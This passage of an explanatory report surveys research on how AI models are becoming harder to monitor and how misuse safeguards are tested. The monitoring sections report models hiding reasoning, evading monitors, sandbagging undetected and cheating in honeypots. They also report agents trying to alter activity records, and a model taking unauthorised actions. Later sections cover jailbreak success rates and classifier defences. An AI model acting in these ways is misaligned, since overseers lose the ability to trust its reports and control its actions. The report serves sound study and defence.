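Here n is the number of tokens in a passage and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and with a one-in-five chance it would be 5. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training reasoned better without writing. The purpose of that training is to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily make better models without also improving this kind of reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved it, but developers have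 more choice about whether to make those changes.

### Whether a model can choose what it writes

A model that still needs to write out its reasoning might learn to leave out the revealing parts. In early 2026 OpenAI tested what it calls "chain-of-thought controllability", a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning. It gave models a task along with a rule about how to reason, such as leaving no spaces between words, and counted how often the reasoning obeyed the rule. The frontier models it tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. OpenAI took the low scores as good news, since a model that cannot follow a simple rule about its reasoning might also be unable to disguise that reasoning.

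The trade publication Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra when the two produced reasoning of similar length. This increase makes Astra harder to monitor, although Forkast describes it as an improvement.

In a similar experiment, UK AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Ifeng reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. In simulations, recent models also evaded detection more often than earlier ones when monitors saw only their actions, though the monitors caught nearly all of the most elaborate attempts.

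These experiments test whether AI models can hide their reasoning when told to, and a model that can may never do so unprompted. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would take models that pursue harmful goals of their own and see whether they can control their reasoning to evade monitoring. Such models are hard to find, so researchers use instructions as a substitute. OpenAI also told some models that it was monitoring them, to give them a more realistic reason to hide something, and this raised controllability slightly. UK AISI likewise limits its finding to models that received explicit instructions, and has no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

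OpenAI's findings about the cause are not fully consistent. The early-2026 study found that controllability increased with a model's size but fell quickly with more post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. The November study found that reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote. The two studies may have looked at different amounts or kinds of training. In the earlier study, OpenAI admitted that it did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. The November study calls both controllability and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

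### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, says the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and could sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. Forkast reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade a monitor that read only the chain of thought, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol.

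OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. If Astra could do this, a monitor would learn little from even long chains of thought. Without that ability, Astra can mostly hide only what it can do with little reasoning, so OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to easier tasks.

The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. For example, suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor flags 90 of them. Its successor misbehaves 90 times, but the monitor flags only half because the model is harder to read. Flags fall from 90 to 45, while undetected cases rise from 10 to 45. OpenAI has other evidence that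 Astra behaves better, so reduced detection is probably not the whole explanation, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when a model's reasoning reveals less.

Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to Ifeng. These admissions have some credibility because a company gains little by telling customers that its newest product is harder to check.

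Ifeng also reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. The chain of thought was therefore still informative about behaviour nobody had asked for, even in a model that can hide a good deal when asked to.

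UK AISI similarly considers monitoring still useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, and expects that monitors relying only on actions or written reasoning may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters now because developers cannot guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and agents failed to do so in several incidents in 2026, including one during the institute's own testing.

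Developers may be able to slow or reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They measure this with mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the answer Y before reading anything, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. If a model answers yes or no equally often, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is then one bit if the reasoning always reveals the answer and zero if it gives no clue.

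The method needs no monitor during training, so it avoids teaching the model to fool one. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one because it was trained to reason more briefly and another because it was trained against a monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. The main doubt is whether reasoning that predicts an answer also reveals the motive behind it. For example, a model might state in its reasoning exactly which lines of a program it will change, but not why.

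### Tests that models notice

Ifeng reports that in 96% of the episodes of one UK AISI test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In another case, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching.

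A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and may behave the same either way. The 96% figure would also be less worrying if the model considered this just as often during real work, because doing so would not by itself help it tell tests from real work. The concern for oversight is how much the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested.

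Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs of awareness that they are being tested. Its investigators use tools that interpret a model's internal activations, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that becomes more cautious in a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats the test as a game with no consequences may look more dangerous.

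*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot where it could cheat by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

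The effect is large, but the work took a couple of days and compared the two versions in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Other results in the same post make the effect more plausible. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the researcher's honeypots, but it exploited the flawed scoring of an ordinary programming task. If it was recognizing the honeypots, its low cheating rate there is weak evidence of how it works for a customer. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it, so a gap this large also fails the company's own standard.

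### Reading the numbers inside a model

Anthropic's scores depend on internal activations, which a model produces even when it writes none of its reasoning down. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small program that looks for one pattern. Researchers build a probe for dishonesty in roughly four steps:

1. They collect examples of honest and dishonest answers and label them.
2. They run the examples through the model and record its activations, often thousands of numbers for each token.
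3. They find a weight for each number so that the weighted total tends to be high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones.
4. When the model is in use, the probe calculates the same total from new activations and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold.

The last two steps amount to a short formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The x values are the activations, the w values are the weights, and b shifts the result up or down. The score lies between 0 and 1. A probe needs very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations and the probe only has to multiply them by the weights and add the results.

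The main difficulty in training a probe to detect deception is finding examples. Researchers rarely have many real cases of a model deceiving someone, so they often use text the model did not produce, or train a model to misbehave so that they know what to look for. The probe can then learn to detect something that happens to accompany dishonesty in those examples, such as a nervous tone, and fail when the model lies without it.

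Results so far are mixed. *Rogue AI agents* recounts research by UK AISI on models that deliberately underperform. Probes trained on text from other sources detected this well, while a monitor without access to the models' internals got worse as the tasks became harder. Overseers would want this from a second source of evidence. But the probes also got worse in later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and models trained to misbehave.

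UK AISI was still cautious in December, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers do not yet understand well. Anthropic's audits show that a developer can already get useful information from activations when it has time to investigate a transcript. Stopping an agent mid-task is harder because the method has to be quick and right most of the time. For now, reading activations can supplement reading the chain of thought, but there is little evidence that it could replace it.

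### Whether more capable models behave worse

A model that is harder to read is not necessarily more inclined to do harm. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, treat these as separate quantities. They borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires motivation, ability and weak control all at once, and score AI models on each:

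loss-of-control score = M × C × E

M stands for a misaligned motive, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, C for the capability to cause harm, and E for the ability to evade monitoring. Because the three are multiplied, a low value for any of them keeps the product low. For example, a very capable model with scores of 0.1 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for evasion gets 0.018. A less capable one with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.12, almost seven times as much.

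The team scored 13 models, including several from Chinese companies, on 29 tasks and found that capability alone could not explain the differences in risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control, and the two differed in how well they evaded monitoring.

To test whether the scores predicted failures, the team ran the models through 400 simulated cases, with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, as the monitor. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and the monitor missed it. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is high, but with only 13 models, a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation.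 The simulations are also a stand-in for a real loss of control, which nobody has to compare them with.

One result supports the more pessimistic view, at least for Alibaba's Qwen models. The versions with extended reasoning were more capable than those without it, and they also scored higher on misaligned motives. However, extra training and monitoring aimed at a model's particular weaknesses made it fail less without reducing its general performance much.

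In a set of honeypots that peralice is helping to develop, the newly released Fable 5.2 cheated least, in about 10% of attempts on average and mostly in two of the environments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the next-lowest rate, at about 30%. Fable 5.2's result shows that cheating does not have to rise with each new release.

That low rate may be partly due to Fable 5.2 recognising the honeypots, given how far its cheating fell when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. According to the same post, Fable 5.2 also seems to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. Its real improvement may therefore be smaller than the gap between 10% and 30% suggests.

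Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one of the company's tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unauthorised actions more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions to see what the model would attempt. OpenAI had also tested Sol without its safeguards, so the filters probably do not explain the disagreement. More likely, the two sets of scenarios gave the models different incentives to overstep, and a model trained to stay within bounds in one kind of situation did not do so in the other.

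## Tests of the safeguards that are meant to stop misuse

AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's filters for its tests, but customers get the model with them on. Filters are one of several safeguards against misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into five kinds. Developers filter the data a model learns from, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, control who can use it, and test it before release. The survey covers misuse by people outside governments that involves cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

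GovAI treats testing before release as a way to decide whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards. The other measures block people directly, which testing alone does not do. They differ in how much information is available about the request and the person making it.

### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can remove dangerous material, such as papers on making a virus more infectious, from the text a model learns from. No jailbreak can then extract it, because the model never learned it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such filtering as a potentially powerful way to control what models can do, but warns that experiments with it are slow, expensive and error-prone. A developer who suspects that a filter removed too much may have to train another model to find out.

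This kind of filter works on documents before anyone makes a request, so it can't take a user's purpose into account. If it removes the details of how a virus enters cells, vaccine researchers lose them along with everyone else. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective filtering is in practice. More capable models may be better at working out the missing facts from related material, and an agent with a browser may be able to look them up.

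### Training a model to refuse

Developers train the model itself to decline requests that look harmful, based on the whole conversation. This takes little extra computation because it needs no second program, but the model has only the information the user provides, and a jailbreak can get it to comply.

Safeguards are much easier to bypass in some developers' models than in others. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the company's next generation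 of models, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including biology and cyberattacks.

Specialised biological AI models cannot refuse requests, because they learn from material such as protein sequences instead of conversation and cannot recognise what a user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that making them safe depends mostly on controls outside the model.

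### Filters on requests and answers

A filter of this kind is usually a smaller AI model, called a classifier, that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Someone who persuades the main model to help still has to get the answer past the classifier. Anthropic's first study of its system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The company wrote rules about which content to allow and trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. The second classifier checked each answer as the main model wrote it, so it could cut the answer off partway through.

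The first system refused 0.38% of real customers' requests, rightly or wrongly, and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use in a product. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to make it stronger and cheaper to run. They had people attack four designs in turn, looking for a single approach that would make a model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

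| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Customers' requests refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

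The second design is stronger because some answers look harmless until one reads them next to the request. Most of the last design's savings in computation come from a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activations. The probe needs very little computing power to check every conversation, and it passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier, and would refuse 500 out of a million requests. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the best probe by itself let about 1.4% succeed.

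Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and none that worked on all eight questions. Against the first design, they had found four that worked on all eight, after an average of 27 hours each.

These results are good, but the differences between the designs are less certain than they appear in the table. If the last design were no better than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a roughly even chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the first design, that chance would be about 12%. Little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from the redesign, because the first design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The paid attackers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the third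 design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A successful jailbreak can make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham's team tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. But UK AISI found jailbreaks that left models almost as accurate as they would have been with no safeguards.

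### Watching accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time will miss it. Account monitoring can also use payment details, internet addresses and the timing of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company used such clues to trace groups of accounts to particular AI companies. Some of the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

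Banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in these groups, replacements appeared within hours, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Analysis after the fact also can't retract an answer that a user has already received.

Privacy limits monitoring as well. Many businesses want an AI company to keep no record of what their staff ask. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system in which business customers store these records in cloud accounts they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects trade secrets but leaves Anthropic more dependent on automated checks and on customers' willingness to investigate their own employees.

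### Limiting access to vetted users

A developer can also release the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted organisations. Mythos 5.1 has separate access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI took a similar approach at the US government's request in June 2026, when it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners.

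*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* ranks access control as the most important safeguard for biological models, because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others. It is also the only safeguard that can directly establish who is asking and whether they have permission to do the work. But it depends on good identity checks, which companies may not have. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Vetting also shuts out many people with good reasons to use a model. Mythos 5.1, for example, was available at launch only to certain American organisations.

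### Whether safeguards have become stronger

Safeguards on the best-defended models have become much stronger, most clearly in biology, but those on other models remain weak. There is little evidence that models become harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable.

UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, but the effort required had changed a great deal. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer.

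The same institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much money and effort each company spends on its defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret inputs that its weaker filter cannot.

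Later tests found no universal jailbreak in some models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. They combined known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks and had experts design another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

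| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last figure is a statistical lower limit, and the true cost could be far higher. The figure applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that an expert might do better, and the tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's tests could not find. The tests are better evidence of how much the four models differ, since all four faced the same attacks.

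Progress also varies by field. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other field they found at least as many as before. Finding one for cyberattacks at random cost only $24. UK AISI likewise found that models were often much easier to jailbreak outside biology, and it suggests that a field with few innocent uses may be easier to defend. Companies also sometimes build a filter for one field only. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters for Fable 5, for example, cover fraud and scams only if they involve malicious software or other hacking, so a fraudster who asks for a polite email in a finance director's name would probably not trigger them.

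Timm and colleagues point out that if one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore do most to prevent misuse that requires abilities weaker models lack.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June centred on whether a jailbreak had revealed anything dangerous. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government restricted the model three days after its release and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary programming. The company maintained that the jailbreak had revealed nothing dangerous, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest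 in that conclusion, but it is right to judge a jailbreak by whether less capable models can already do the same things.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first factor, the other three are not scored. The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led an AI model to discover the vulnerability that month would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

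### Why dual-use requests limit any filter

Many requests are dual-use, meaning that both legitimate and malicious users have reason to make them. A company's security team may ask an AI model to find weaknesses in a program so that the team can fix them, and a criminal may want the same list so that he can break in. If the two send identical words, a filter that checks only the words must treat them identically. If 1,000 people send the request and ten of them are criminals, the filter can either block everyone, including 990 legitimate users, or help all ten criminals. More training would not help the filter tell them apart, because the AI company would need information about the users themselves.

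Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits those that help attackers much more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, and allows clearly benign ones, such as debugging. The other two are high-risk dual-use requests, such as breaking into a system to test its security, and low-risk dual-use requests, such as finding flaws that other AI models can already find. Fable 5's filters are meant to block the high-risk requests until Anthropic can better establish who is making them. They also block a large share of the low-risk requests, because Anthropic deliberately includes a "safety margin" that stops some requests that are probably innocent.

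In biology, too, a malicious user can present dangerous work as legitimate research, because some medical research uses pathogens or toxins. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

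### The price of caution

How cautious a filter should be depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, D the extra harm that answering a malicious user would do, and B the benefit of answering an honest one. Blocking the request makes sense if

p × D > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + D). Suppose an honest user gains £20 from an answer. If a malicious user could do £5,000 of extra harm with it, the company should block the request when there is more than about a one-in-250 chance of malice. If the extra harm is £1 million, it should do so when the chance is more than about one in 50,000. The numbers are invented, and nobody can put a reliable value on helping someone develop a biological weapon, but the formula shows why a company might block thousands of innocent people to stop one. D counts only extra harm, so it shrinks to almost nothing if the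 user can get the same answer elsewhere.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology requests to a less capable model because it judged that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not find elsewhere. It chose a broad filter because building a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it introduced a new filter that cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Patients can now more easily ask Fable 5 about their blood tests, but requests about professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

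Cybersecurity filters also became less intrusive. Anthropic expected programmers to have about 60% fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's earlier filters. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. A fall in wrongful refusals may therefore mean that a filter has become more accurate or that its owner has become more permissive, and only greater accuracy improves both safety and usefulness.

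Refusal rates also don't measure some of the drawbacks of safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes another restriction on Fable 5, under which the model would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately limit its effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that people expect to be told when a tool won't do what they ask. Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened wouldn't know to complain about it or look for a better one.

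Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call the general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They divide misuse into stages. A malicious person gains access to a capability and uses it to do harm, and then the authorities and others can respond. Measures at the first stage tend to be the least targeted. For example, a ban on all violent text would stop some threats but also prevent a novelist from writing a murder scene. Removing a fake image from social media or prosecuting whoever made it affects far fewer innocent people.

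They therefore prefer later measures where these work. They consider restricting capabilities most justified when the harm is especially great, when later measures would not be enough, or when a developer can restrict access without affecting many legitimate users. Biological weapons meet the first two conditions, since nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Phishing emails mostly don't, because banks and email providers have later chances to stop the fraud.

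### Models that nobody can take back

The developer of an open-weight model can filter its training data and train it to refuse harmful requests, but can't monitor it after release, and users can switch off any filter that comes with it. According to UK AISI, basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. If someone discovers a serious jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies that people already have. Anderljung and Hazell add that users may restore dangerous abilities that a developer removed, which limits what data filtering can achieve. UK AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well-defended closed models.

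How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the frontier. UK AISI put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025. An index of popular tests gave the lower figure, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete gave the higher one. The institute suggests the estimates may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily for popular tests, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

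Estimates of the gap vary just as widely for a single model. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months.

CAISI's method treats AI models like pupils sitting an exam. It estimates an ability for each model, θ, and a difficulty for each question, δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

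p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's ability scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's estimate is probably a better guide to ability on unfamiliar tasks than DeepSeek's. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead, and the US commerce secretary used CAISI's 2025 evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, and some of them are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them.

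A model that trails the most capable ones can still be dangerous. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights (CAISI, 2026). They had it attempt a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

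Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

Safeguards on frontier models can still give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn that an ability exists and when malicious people can use it cheaply. Fable 5 was released in June 2026, so if CAISI's eight-month gap held, an open model would match it in about February 2027. Software companies could use the restricted models during those months to find and fix flaws. The buffer helps less against biological threats if vaccines and better detection take years to develop.

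### Copying abilities without the safeguards

Distillation is one way to shorten the gap. A developer sends many requests to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Computer Weekly notes that frontier companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

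In distillation, a developer trains a copy on another model's answers, and the copy can gain many of the original's skills without its safeguards. Filters and account checks are separate from the original model, so the copy can't learn them from its answers. The copy could learn to refuse if the collected answers included enough refusals, but a developer who wants programming skills has no need to collect them. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety risk because another company could release the copied abilities without adequate protection.

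eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately, so monitors had to look for links between accounts. Just Security attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to one company, MiniMax. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of almost 29 million more, according to the Center for AI Safety.

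In an April 2026 memo, the White House made the same accusation against China more broadly. According to ASIS International, the memo described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations as groundless and said distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. The counts of exchanges come mostly from companies that want to protect their products, and they measure only the amount of text exchanged. They don't show how much the copying companies' models improved, or how much of that progress came from the companies' own research.

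## Trials of how much AI helps would-be attackers

A model with weak safeguards adds to the danger only if it gives attackers uplift, which researchers measure in trials with people.

### How an uplift trial works

A careful trial has five steps:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices who have never worked in a laboratory.
2. They choose a harmless task that needs many of the same skills as the harmful one.
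3. They assign people at random to use AI or go without it, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.
4. Graders score the work without knowing who had AI.
5. The researchers compare the scores.

Suppose 10% of the comparison group succeed and 25% of the AI group do. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or 2.5 times the success rate. Many studies report an odds ratio instead:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

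Here p₁ is the AI group's success rate and p₀ is the comparison group's. The odds ratio in the example is 3, which sounds more impressive than 2.5 but describes the same result.

The comparison group can usually use the internet, because otherwise facts that anyone can look up would count as help from the model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares novices using the company's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an open-weight model that attackers could already get, because the company wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to the risk. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

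How much uplift a trial finds can depend on what the new model is compared with. If 10% of people succeed with the internet, 25% with an existing model and 26% with a new one, the new model offers a large uplift over the internet and almost none over the existing model. The comparison with the existing model is the better guide to the effect of a single release. But if ten releases in a row each raised the success rate by a tenth of its previous level, the rate would end up about 2.6 times as high, even though no company's trial would have shown more than a small increase.

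### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public laboratory trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' misuse filters off, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. They had goals, equipment and a stock of materials, but no instructions.

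The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Hong's team had made assumptions about this when planning the trial, and experts and experienced forecasters made their own predictions:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result depends on only five people in one group and four in the other, so it can't show that AI was useless. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but they are also consistent with no benefit, and probably not with a fivefold one.

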